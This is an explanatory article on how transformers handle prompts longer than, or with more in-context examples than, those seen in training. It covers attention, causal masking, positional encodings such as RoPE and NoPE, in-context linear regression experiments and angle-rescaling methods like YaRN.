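# Length and example-count generalisation in transformers: positional encodings and longer in-context prompts

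## In-context examples, attention and position codes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some experiments, lists of numbers) and predicts what comes next. In-context learning is the ability of a trained transformer to do a task using examples in its input. Given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a capable model continues with "dog". Each completed pair is a demonstration, or in-context example, and the unanswered input at the end is the query.

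A network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while it processes a prompt. The prompt affects only the intermediate values that the network computes for it, and these are not kept afterwards. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) gives the example of a prompt of opposites, where the model sees "up → down, low → high" and answers "small" with "big". Given a different prompt, the same weights can produce English nouns instead.

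A transformer trained on prompts with few demonstrations often stops improving or gets worse when a prompt contains many, even though each demonstration adds information about the task. Length generalisation means keeping accuracy on prompts with more tokens than any in training. Example-count generalisation means keeping or improving accuracy on prompts with more demonstrations than any in training. Most attempts to improve either one change how attention handles position or demonstrations.

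### Attention and the causal mask

Each layer of a transformer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the architecture, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt; the field uses one word for both.) The score of token i for token j compares the query vector of i with the key of j:

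sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m

Here m is the number of entries in a key. Without the division, scores between long vectors grow so large that training slows down. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the weights combine the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The exponentials make every weight positive and the division makes each token's weights sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of values. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

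Language models learn by predicting the next token, and they could copy it if each token could attend to later ones. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score for every later token to −∞ before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero.

Suppose there are three tokens and each vector has one entry, so m = 1. The keys are 2, 1 and 0, the values are 10, 20 and 30, and all three queries equal 1. Every token has the scores 2, 1 and 0 before masking. The mask removes none of token 3's scores. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights in the last row.

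| Token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 14.2 |

Without the mask all three rows would be identical, because the query vectors are.

### Why attention needs help with order

The attention score formula does not include token positions. Without a mask, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

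The causal mask weakens this symmetry but doesn't remove it. If the first two tokens in the example are swapped, token 3 still gets 14.2, since it averages over the same set. The other two outputs change: the token with value 10 now comes second and gets 12.7, while the token with value 20 comes first and keeps its own value. A second layer would take these changed vectors as input, so a stack of layers preserves some information about order. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that causal language models with no position code stay competitive with standard ones, and that approximate absolute positions can be recovered from their internal vectors. They conjectured that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each one.

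Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced part of the absolute position information in attention to the softmax denominator. Because of the causal mask, the denominator has one term for the first token, two for the second, and so on. They measured traces of absolute position in three families of language models and estimated that the mask accounts for between 49% and 80% of the trace over the first five positions. Beyond about 25 tokens the trace is small, because adding one term to a long sum changes it very little. The mask therefore gives little information about position in the later parts of a long prompt.

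Transformers encode token order in several ways. Vaswani and colleagues computed a vector from sines and cosines of each token's position and added it to the token's vector before the first layer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead use a table of learned vectors, one per position, so positions past the end of the table have no vector. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) leaves the token vectors unchanged and rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its position, so the positional part of the attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports that open language models have mostly used RoPE since 2022; the Llama and Qwen families both use it.

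Relative-position biases act later, by adding to the attention score a number that depends only on the distance between tokens. The language model T5 learns these numbers, while ALiBi, the scheme used in BLOOM, fixes them as a penalty that grows with distance.

The remaining option is to add no position code, which the literature calls NoPE. Kimi K3, a prominent recent large model with an advertised window of one million tokens, also has no explicit position code. It is a poor test of NoPE for ordinary transformers, though, because most of its layers carry a running state from token to token, and Li attributes the model's sensitivity to order to those layers.

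### The standard test: in-context linear regression

The effect of example count is hard to study on ordinary text because a language model may have already learned the task in training, in which case the demonstrations only indicate which task to do. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks. The simplest of these, in-context linear regression, has become the usual test bed.

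For each training prompt, the experimenters drew a new list w of d = 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. This w is the prompt's hidden rule and is unrelated to the network's own weights. They drew the inputs x₁, x₂, … in the same way, also with 20 entries each, and computed each answer as y = w · x. The network receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, up to a final x whose y it has to predict. Each x and each y takes one token. Because y is a single number, they padded it with zeros to the length of x, and a learned linear map then converts both into vectors of the size the network uses internally.

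The network uses the GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Because of the causal mask, one pass over a prompt gives a prediction after each number of demonstrations, starting from zero, and the training loss is the mean squared error over all these predictions. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 new prompts, each with its own rule, so it covered about 32 million rules. It began with easier prompts of 11 pairs, in which only five entries of x were non-zero, and grew to 41 pairs with all 20 entries in use.

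The reference predictor is least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the demonstrations and, where several fit equally well, the shortest of them. Each demonstration supplies one linear equation in d unknowns. For example, with d = 2, the demonstration x = (1, 2), y = 1 is satisfied by (1, 0), (3, −1) and every other point on the line through them. A second demonstration, x = (2, 1), y = 5, leaves only (3, −1). In 20 dimensions, twenty demonstrations are enough to determine w, because twenty Gaussian inputs are almost never linearly dependent. With fewer, least squares recovers only the component of w in the span of the inputs. Its expected error after k demonstrations, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1, is 1 − k/d for k up to d. With d = 20, the error is one half after ten demonstrations and zero from twenty onwards.

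The trained transformer follows this curve closely. Garg and colleagues measured an error of 0.02 at 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 at 40. Memorising the training rules cannot explain this accuracy, since even the best match among the 32 million rules would leave an error of about 0.2. Researchers are still studying how the network reaches it. Attention multiplies vectors, but an exact least-squares solution requires a matrix inverse, which involves division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) shows how a simplified form of attention can compute the exact solution, and gives a numerical example in which a trained network uses this construction.

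Least squares is the best possible reference only for the clean version of the task, with Gaussian rules and exact answers. Panwar and colleagues describe the ideal more generally as a Bayesian predictor, which averages over all the rules compatible with the prompt, weighted by how common they were in training. When the answers are noisy, a predictor that shrinks its estimate of w towards zero does better than ordinary least squares, whose error then has a bump around k = d. Garg and colleagues found the same bump when they gave noisy answers to a transformer trained on exact ones. An error curve that rises near 20 demonstrations can therefore have a cause unrelated to prompt length.

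The order of the demonstrations carries no information in this task. Once there are at least d of them, the least-squares estimate is

ŵ = (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ

and neither sum depends on which pair came first. Adjacency within a pair still matters, because the network has to match each y with its own x. A position code therefore has one useful job here, and anything else it contributes about where a pair stands in the prompt is at best harmless. Lin, Yao and colleagues, in *How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?*, chose the test bed partly for this reason: the data contain no positional pattern, so differences between position codes on long prompts come from the codes. Their introductory experiment trains with 40 demonstrations and tests with up to 100, or 200 tokens.

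### Why training prompts are short

In the regression task, experimenters can generate prompts of any length and choose to stop at 40 pairs. Developers of language models have less choice, because a head computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the prompt length. Each head in each layer computes about 67 million scores at 8,192 tokens and 4.3 billion at 65,536 tokens, which is 64 times the work for eight times the text. Leaving out the masked half doesn't change that ratio. To continue a text, a model must also keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in memory, and as *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) points out, that store grows with the window, the number of tokens a model can handle at once.

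Developers therefore do most of the training on short sequences and lengthen them at the end. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) describes it as common practice to pretrain at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and leave longer sequences to a second stage. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) went from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went from 8,192 to 262,144 in four steps. The later stage uses a small share of the training tokens. Meta used a sequence length of 8,192 for 15.6 trillion of Llama 3's roughly 16.4 trillion training tokens, according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026).

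Long training documents are also hard to find. The Apertus team wanted a fixed quantity of image-and-text material at each step, but documents that were long enough supplied only 79% of it at 32,768 tokens, 47% at 65,536 and 34% at 131,072. Shorter documents made up the difference at those three lengths, and only the longest step had enough long documents of its own. Long documents also don't necessarily teach a model to use distant text. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* cites one 2026 project that calls the existing sources "finite resources and often scarce in long-distance dependencies". The team behind SmolLM3, another open model, added more books, code repositories and long web pages and saw no further gain on two long-context benchmarks.

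The shortage is probably worse for demonstrations. If each demonstration takes 200 tokens, an 8,192-token window holds about forty, and showing a thousand labelled cases would take 200,000 tokens. Some models now accept prompts of that size, but the long documents in their training data are mostly books and code, which seldom consist of a thousand solved instances of one task.

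## Longer prompts and more examples are different tests

A prompt with N demonstrations of t tokens each and a query of q tokens has L = N × t + q tokens. If L_train and N_train are the largest prompt length and example count in training, then length generalisation concerns prompts with L > L_train, and example-count generalisation concerns prompts with N > N_train. Many papers use a looser idea of length. For example, *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) defines length generalisation as "the ability to generalize from shorter to longer inputs".

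Prompt length and example count can change independently when the number of tokens per demonstration, t, varies. Suppose the training prompts had up to 40 demonstrations of 50 tokens, so L_train is 2,000 plus the query. A prompt with 100 demonstrations of 20 tokens then has a new example count but a familiar length. A prompt with 20 demonstrations of 200 tokens has a familiar example count but is about twice as long as the longest training prompt. In the regression set-up of Garg and colleagues, t is always 2, so L = 2N + 1 and neither L nor N can increase without the other.

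### Four things that grow with a prompt

Two more quantities usually rise with L. One is the largest position index, the highest number the position code receives, which is normally L. The other is the distance from query to evidence, which is how far back the model has to look for the information it needs. The table measures this distance from the last token of the prompt to the end of the nearest demonstration. The baseline prompt has ten 20-token demonstrations and a 20-token query.

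| Prompt | Tokens | Demonstrations | Largest index | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 220 | 10 | 220 | 20 |
| Demonstrations of 40 tokens each | 420 | 10 | 420 | 20 |
| 200 one-token demonstrations | 220 | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Baseline with indices shifted by 200 | 220 | 10 | 420 | 20 |
| 200 irrelevant tokens between demonstrations and query | 420 | 10 | 420 | 220 |
| 200 irrelevant tokens before the first demonstration | 420 | 10 | 420 | 20 |

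Doubling the length of each demonstration leaves the example count at ten, but it raises the largest position index and makes every demonstration except the last end farther from the query. Shifting the baseline prompt's indices gives the same largest index without the extra tokens, so comparing the shifted prompt with the longer one shows roughly how much the extra tokens themselves affect performance. Longer demonstrations may also carry more information or be harder to read, so measuring the effect of length alone requires lengthening them with neutral padding.

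One-token demonstrations let an experimenter change the example count alone, with neutral tokens filling the unused space. Ordinary text does not allow them, since the input and the output each need at least one token, but in numerical tasks x and y can be joined into a single vector, as in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024). The network has to train on this format too, including the neutral tokens, or the test would mix a new example count with a new format. A remark in the same paper suggests that the example count can matter by itself. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer on 1 to 100 demonstrations in steps of ten, using a task where a small random neural network generates the answers. They report, without giving figures, that it did poorly at example counts left out of training. If those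 counts lay between the trained ones, longer training prompts had already covered every position involved.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested OPT, a family of language models with learned position vectors and 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on prompts whose tokens were numbered from k + 1 instead of 1. The text was unchanged, and every index stayed within the trained table. On most of the six tasks, accuracy fell when the numbering did not start at 1, especially with no demonstrations, yet for many prompts some shifted start gave the best accuracy. Larger models were no less sensitive to the shift. Training had included all of these indices, but mostly with other text before them, so having seen an index in training is not always enough for a model to handle it well. A uniform shift does not affect models with purely relative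 encodings. With RoPE, for example, it leaves every attention score unchanged.

Irrelevant text between the demonstrations and the query raises three of the four quantities. Moving that text in front of the first demonstration brings the distance back to 20 and changes nothing else in the table, so comparing the two prompts isolates the effect of distance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian et al., 2025) makes this comparison with the facts of a problem in place of demonstrations and up to 30,000 whitespace tokens as the irrelevant text. With the whitespace between the facts and the question, Llama-3.1-8B lost 48 points on a task that asks for the sum of three variables. With the whitespace in front of the facts, its largest loss on any of four tasks was 20 points. Distance therefore seems to explain only part of the loss.

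Du and colleagues also masked the irrelevant tokens but still counted them in the position indices, so the model could attend only to the tokens of the short prompt. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama and Mistral-7B still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task, and the researchers concluded that length alone reduces performance.

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that reading. In a test where Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a four-digit code among 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with neutral filler and about 0.5 when a mask hid the same filler. Masking leaves a long gap in the position indices that the model never saw in training, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of length. Whitespace filler also lowers accuracy. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral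 text and 36.0% with as much whitespace. Accuracy on the code-finding test fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the filler consisted of statements in the same format as the evidence. Most of that loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same item, and statements that shared only the format reduced accuracy little in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Extra demonstrations that agree with each other may therefore interfere fairly little with retrieval, though a retrieval test cannot establish whether a model learns from them.

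### Training on at most 44 demonstrations

In regression prompts, token count and example count rise together, but an experimenter can still separate the position index from both by changing where the numbering starts. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with d = 8 and noisy answers, where the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt. For each new x, their network outputs a prediction ŷ and an uncertainty σ̂, and it trains on the loss

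log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ̂²)

The first term discourages a needlessly large σ̂, and the second penalises errors more heavily when σ̂ is small. Training used 200,000 batches of 64 prompts.

The researchers trained some networks on prompts with 1 to 44 demonstrations and others on prompts with 45 to 100, then tested all of them on prompts with 1 to 100. Each group had four versions that differed only in their positional encoding. A prompt with 44 demonstrations ends near position 88, and one with 100 ends near position 200.

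| Version | Start of numbering in training | Highest index when training on up to 44 |
|---|---|---|
| No position code | none | none |
| Standard code | always the same | about 88 |
| Small random offset | moved by 0 to 22, new for each prompt | about 110 |
| Large random offset | moved by 0 to 100, new for each prompt | about 188 |

All three versions with a code used the standard numbering in the test. Liu and colleagues describe that code as a vector with the index in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, which differs from GPT-2's usual table of learned vectors. In either form, the standard version was not trained on indices above 88.

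The researchers plotted the gap between the network's uncertainty and that of the ideal Bayesian predictor. Among networks trained on up to 44 demonstrations, the version without positional encodings stayed close to the ideal on longer prompts, while the standard version became much worse. Both offset versions were also trained on prompts of at most 44 demonstrations, but they did significantly better than the standard version at positions that training had covered.

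The offset and standard versions trained on the same example and token counts and differ only in how positions are numbered, so unfamiliar indices must account for a large part of the standard version's failure. But the offsets also change what the network can learn from an index. Under the standard code, a token's index indicates how many demonstrations precede it, and the network can learn to depend on that. A random offset breaks this link. The offset versions may have done better because they had trained on high indices or because they had not learned to use the index as a counter, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

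Example count and token count also increase together, because each demonstration adds two tokens. Distances increase too. In a 100-demonstration prompt, the query is about 200 positions from the earliest demonstration, while two training tokens are never more than about 88 positions apart, whatever the offset. The version without a code handled the longer distances, which suggests that they were not a serious obstacle in this task.

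The networks trained on 45 or more demonstrations did poorly on shorter prompts. Removing the positional code helped, but their error still grew below about 20 demonstrations. Unfamiliar indices cannot explain this growth, because a network without a code has none. A likelier cause is that a handful of demonstrations leaves the eight entries of w uncertain, so the best prediction depends more on how w was distributed in training. A network that always has at least 45 demonstrations in training seldom needs to use that distribution.

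The experiment also casts doubt on some earlier results. The GPT-2 software that many experimenters use adds a positional encoding by default, so studies that did not mean to include one probably did anyway. Liu and colleagues suspect this caused unexplained error spikes in one such study.

### Falling, flat and rising error

Irrelevant text adds no information, so it doesn't change the lowest possible error, and a model passes the test fully if its error stays flat as the text grows. More demonstrations reduce the lowest possible error, so the error of a model that generalises in example count should fall too. If its error stays flat, the model does as well as it did with a shorter prompt but gains nothing from the extra demonstrations, which is a partial failure. If its error rises, the failure is complete, because the user would get a better answer by deleting the extra demonstrations.

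To tell a flat curve from a falling one, there has to be room to fall. With exact answers, the best curve is itself flat from d demonstrations onwards. With noisy answers and Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error of least squares after k demonstrations is

σ² (1 + d / (k − d − 1))

for k > d + 1, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For d = 20 this comes to 2.05σ² at 40 demonstrations and 1.25σ² at 100. A network that matched least squares at 40 and then stayed flat would have 64% more error than least squares at 100, which is easy to see on a plot. The train-below-44 experiment has much less room. With d = 8, the ideal uncertainty falls by only about 5% between 44 and 100 demonstrations, so a network that learned nothing after the 44th would still look nearly ideal. That experiment is good evidence that removing the position code prevents a rising curve, and weak evidence that the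 network goes on learning.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the exact error of a simplified in-context learner and shows that adding examples at test time can only lower it, even past the number used in training. The test example count appears in the formula only in a noise term, which shrinks as the count grows. Using more examples in training, however, can raise the error.

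Language models often do worse than this. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested translation into languages with little training data and found that most of the gain came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations. Quality then levelled off, and it declined near the one-million-token limit. Because the paper plots quality against tokens, the result does not separate the effect of more demonstrations from that of longer ones.

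*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested four modest-sized models on mathematics questions with growing numbers of worked examples. Accuracy rose, peaked and then declined for all four. The paper also tested two Qwen2.5 models built for million-token prompts with up to 1,300 examples. Their accuracy dropped sharply after 900, though less for the larger model.

Accuracy can fall with more demonstrations even if the model is still learning from them. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports lower accuracy with many demonstrations than with few, and traces part of the drop to answers in the wrong format. Grading these answers as wrong raises the measured error even if the model has worked out the right answer.

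### Context scaling and task scaling

Abedsoltan and colleagues split in-context learning into two abilities. A model context-scales if it improves with more demonstrations in the prompt, with the number of training tasks fixed. It task-scales if it improves with more training tasks, with the number of demonstrations fixed. In in-context regression, each training task is one hidden rule w.

They compared an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an older kind of network that has no attention and passes its whole input through layers of weighted sums. The MLP had two layers and 1,024 hidden units. It received all the demonstrations as one list of numbers, padded with zeros when the prompt had fewer than 40. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, both networks improved with more training tasks. With the number of training tasks fixed at 100,000 or a million, only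 the transformer improved as demonstrations were added. In a related experiment, a similar MLP got worse as demonstrations were added.

The difference is in how the two networks read a demonstration. The MLP has separate weights for every place in its input, so it has to learn what to do with the 30th demonstration separately from the 29th. Attention treats all of them with the same operation. Abedsoltan and colleagues show that a single attention layer without any learned matrices can compute

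ŷ = Σᵢ (x · xᵢ) yᵢ

for a new input x. This is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations (up to a scale factor), and the sum accepts any number of terms. When they gave an MLP only the output of such a layer, it context-scaled but did not task-scale. An MLP that received this output together with the raw list did both.

A model can show context scaling on prompts no longer than those in training. The comparison used 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations in both training and testing. A transformer could succeed at all five and still fail at 41, so the comparison provides evidence of learning from demonstrations within the training range but little evidence of example-count generalisation. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean training a language model with a longer window. It found that the best window depends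 on the test text. Performance was best on the dataset with the shortest examples after training with a 512-token window, and on the dataset with the longest examples after training with an 8,192-token window.

The contrast between transformers and MLPs also depends on the set-up. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained networks on in-context regression with d = 8 and a fixed number of demonstrations. Given enough computation, MLPs came as close to the ideal error as transformers did. When trained on longer prompts, the MLPs deteriorated quickly, and beyond 26 demonstrations they did no better than always answering zero. Transformers stayed near the ideal but became less stable. The steadiest network was the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention but applies small MLPs alternately across the demonstrations and across the entries of each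 one. It stayed at the ideal error even on very long prompts, so attention is not the only way to use many demonstrations. However, each network was tested at the length it was trained on, so these results don't show whether a Mixer trained on short prompts would keep improving on longer ones.

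## Positions beyond the training range

Liu and colleagues found that a network with a standard position code became much worse on prompts with more than the 44 demonstrations used in training, and that changing only the position numbering recovered much of the lost performance. The type of failure at an unfamiliar index depends on the kind of position code. If a network is trained on regression prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, its longest prompt has 81 tokens, two per demonstration plus the query, at indices 0 to 80. A test prompt with 100 demonstrations has 201 tokens, so indices 81 to 200 did not occur in training.

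### Learned tables

If every training prompt ends at index 80, the vector for index 150 in a learned position table never affects the loss, so training does not fit it to the task. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that such a vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training applies weight decay. Either way, it carries no information about the task. The software may give no warning when a longer prompt uses these vectors, because the table often has more rows than the training prompts use.

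With a learned positional encoding, the attention score of token n for token t depends on the position vectors of both. The query comes last in the prompt, so in a prompt of 201 tokens its position vector is untrained. This disturbs its scores for all the demonstrations, including the early ones, whose position vectors are trained.

Singh and colleagues tested positions beyond the training range with a single attention head that had to copy the second-to-last token. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens drawn from 20 symbols, so chance accuracy was 5%. Accuracy was 100% within that range and about 7% on longer sequences. The trained head attended to a fixed place among the first 16 positions, regardless of sequence length. Stretching the trained table of position vectors over the longer sequence, repeating its last vector and rescaling the indices all left accuracy at chance. In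 a two-layer network that had to output a shifted copy of the whole sequence, accuracy at 48 tokens was 37%, close to the one third of positions that training had covered. *Rational Transductors* (2026) also reports accuracy falling to chance beyond a training length of 40.

A learned position table can work well if training covers every position. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) trained every position vector and found learned tables more powerful than NoPE, in theory and in experiments. Position indices in training must reach the highest index used later, as they did in the random-offset versions of Liu and colleagues.

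### Sinusoidal codes

The sinusoidal code of Vaswani and colleagues has a vector for every index. The vector's m entries form m/2 pairs, and at index i, pair j holds

sin(i θⱼ) and cos(i θⱼ), with θⱼ = 10000^(−2(j−1)/m)

Pair j rotates by θⱼ radians per token. The first pair rotates by one radian per token, so it completes a cycle about every six tokens. The slowest pairs take tens of thousands of tokens per cycle.

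A sinusoidal code fails at long range because its slow pairs take values they never took in training. When m = 64, for example, the 17th pair has a speed of 0.01. Its cosine falls from 1 to 0.70 over the training indices, 0 to 80, and is −0.42 at index 200. The network has never received a negative number in that entry. The first pair completed about thirteen cycles in training, so its values at index 200 are within the range it covered then. Because only some entries in a late token's vector are outside their training range, this failure is harder to spot than a missing row in a table.

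*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) describes the same problem for the prompt as a whole. The position vectors of a short prompt occupy only a few directions in the space of token vectors, leaving the rest for the tokens' meaning. As the prompt grows, the position vectors spread into directions that carried only meaning during training.

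### Rotary codes

RoPE's rotations use the same speeds θⱼ. If the j-th pair of entries in a query or key vector at position t is (a, b), RoPE replaces it with

(a cos tθⱼ − b sin tθⱼ, a sin tθⱼ + b cos tθⱼ)

Writing Rₜ for this rotation of all the pairs, the attention score of token n for token t is

sₙₜ = (Rₙ qₙ) · (Rₜ kₜ) / √m = qₙ · (Rₜ₋ₙ kₜ) / √m

The second form follows because rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. Rotating both back by the query's angle leaves qₙ unrotated and kₜ rotated by the difference between the two angles. Position therefore affects the score only through the offset t − n.

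With RoPE, a rule learned for one offset holds at every prompt length. In a copying test by Singh and colleagues, the head with RoPE put its highest attention on the correct token at every length. Its accuracy fell only from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48, which they attribute to more tokens competing for attention.

Their test required the head to find a neighbouring token, an offset that occurs in every training sequence. The earliest demonstrations in a long prompt are at distances that never occurred in training. The 17th pair turns by at most 0.8 radians (46 degrees) between any two tokens of an 81-token prompt, but by 2 radians (115 degrees) between tokens 200 apart. Suppose a head learned to attend to distant demonstrations using this pair, with query and key entries that point the same way. Within the training range, the pair always raises the score by at least 0.70 of its full amount.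 At distance 200, it lowers the score by 0.42 of that amount.

In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well transformers with 345 million parameters, trained on 8,000-token sequences, could find one planted item in sequences of different lengths. With RoPE, accuracy was 100% at 8,000 tokens and zero at 16,000. A version trained with HoPE, which keeps RoPE's fast pairs but gives the slow ones no position information, scored 99% at 16,000 tokens, 75% at 32,000 and zero at 128,000. The failure at twice the training length therefore seems to come from the slow pairs, but something else limits the model at longer lengths.

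### Rescaling the angles

Several methods adapt a trained RoPE model to longer prompts by slowing its rotations. Position interpolation divides every index by the same factor:

i → i / s, where s is the new maximum divided by the old one

In the regression example, s = 200 / 80 = 2.5, so index 200 becomes 80 and index 50 becomes 20. The 17th pair now turns by at most 0.8 radians, the same maximum as in training.

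Interpolation can disrupt attention to nearby tokens. Neighbours are 0.4 apart instead of 1, so the first pair of dimensions turns by 23 degrees between them instead of 57. A head that used the 57-degree turn to find the previous token would now look two or three tokens back. In regression, this would disturb the matching of each y with its own x. According to *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (2023), interpolation methods need further training on long sequences to adjust the model to the finer spacing, and this training takes a lot of compute.

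Another method changes the base b, which is 10,000 in the formula for θⱼ. Because the first pair's speed is 1 for any base, a larger base leaves it alone and slows the other pairs progressively. The choice

b′ = b × s^(m/(m−2))

divides the speed of the slowest pair by exactly s. With s = 2.5 and m = 64, the new base is about 25,750. Neighbouring tokens keep nearly their old angles in the fast pairs, but the 17th pair turns by 1.25 radians at distance 200, still beyond its trained maximum of 0.8. A change of base protects short distances better than interpolation does, and brings the middle pairs only part of the way back into range.

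YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor s and uses intermediate factors for those in between. It also multiplies all the attention scores by a constant slightly above one, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an attention temperature correction. Hu and colleagues applied YaRN to their RoPE model without retraining it, setting s to the prompt length divided by the training length. They tested the model on finding one planted item and on following a chain of variable assignments.

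| Prompt length (tokens) | One item, RoPE alone | One item, with YaRN | Chain, with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 99% | 21% |
| 32,000 | 0% | 92% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 128,000 | 0% | 44% | 1% |

Restoring accuracy from 0% to 99% without changing any weights is strong evidence that the model could still do the task and that unfamiliar angles caused the failure. Accuracy on the chain task recovers much less. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) likewise reports that rescaled versions of RoPE do not necessarily generalise better on tasks where the model has to learn an algorithm. Learning from many demonstrations also requires combining information from many places, so good results on finding one item may overstate how much rescaling would help with many-demonstration prompts.

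### Leaving the code out

Panwar and colleagues gave the first clear result for in-context regression. They trained networks like those of Garg and colleagues, with d = 20 and up to 40 demonstrations, on ordinary regression and on a sparse version where only three entries of w are non-zero. With positional encodings, the networks did badly on prompts with more than 40 demonstrations. Removing the encodings significantly reduced the error on these longer prompts and barely changed the error within the training range, so they left positional encodings out of their other experiments by default.

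The evidence is a plot of error curves for exact answers, in which removing the positional encoding prevents much of the rise in error. The best possible curve is already flat from 20 demonstrations onwards, so the plot cannot show whether the network uses the extra demonstrations.

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared sinusoidal vectors, RoPE, ALiBi, T5's learned bias and no positional encoding (NoPE) on ten synthetic tasks, including copying, reversing, sorting and adding numbers. For each task and option, they trained a new decoder (a transformer with a causal mask) of about 107 million parameters. They generated the data for eight tasks, with problem sizes of 1 to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. The other two tasks were existing datasets with their own long test sets.

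Nearly all the networks solved problems of the sizes seen in training. On larger problems, NoPE had the best average rank, followed closely by T5's bias, then ALiBi, with the sinusoidal code and RoPE lowest. This result made NoPE a serious option for long inputs. However, an average rank does not show how large the differences were, and even the best-ranked method can fail on a task.

### How the causal mask supplies positions

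A single attention head can do the counting that Haviv and colleagues conjectured. Suppose every sequence begins with a special start token and the head gives every token the same score. Because of the causal mask, the token at position t attends to t tokens, with a weight of 1/t on each. If the head's value is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others, its output at position t is 1/t, which the layer's small MLP can then convert into t. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe the same kind of head as a general counting device, since it can compute the fraction of tokens so far that meet any given condition.

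Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the first layer of a decoder with no positional encoding (NoPE) can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can use them to make attention depend on distance. For example, the query vector at position n can store (1, −n) in two entries, and the key vector at position t can store (t, 1) in the same entries. These entries add t − n, the offset between the two tokens, to the attention score. In the networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained, NoPE's attention patterns most resembled those of T5's relative bias.

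Like the softmax trace that Ruscio and colleagues measured, the 1/t signal fades with length. The values 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17, but 1/80 and 1/81 differ by only 0.00015. An MLP trained on 81-token prompts received no input below 1/81, or 0.0123, during training, but the last token of a 201-token prompt gives it 0.005. A NoPE network that relies on such a signal can therefore also receive position values outside its training range.

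### Training on randomised positions

Another approach keeps the positional encoding and changes the position indices used in training. An earlier method draws random integers from a range larger than the training length. Random Float Sampling, from Shimizu and colleagues, uses fractional values instead. For a training sequence of n tokens, it draws n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and multiplies them by 1,000 to get the indices. The gaps between neighbouring tokens vary at random, so the network has to learn to use token order rather than a fixed spacing.

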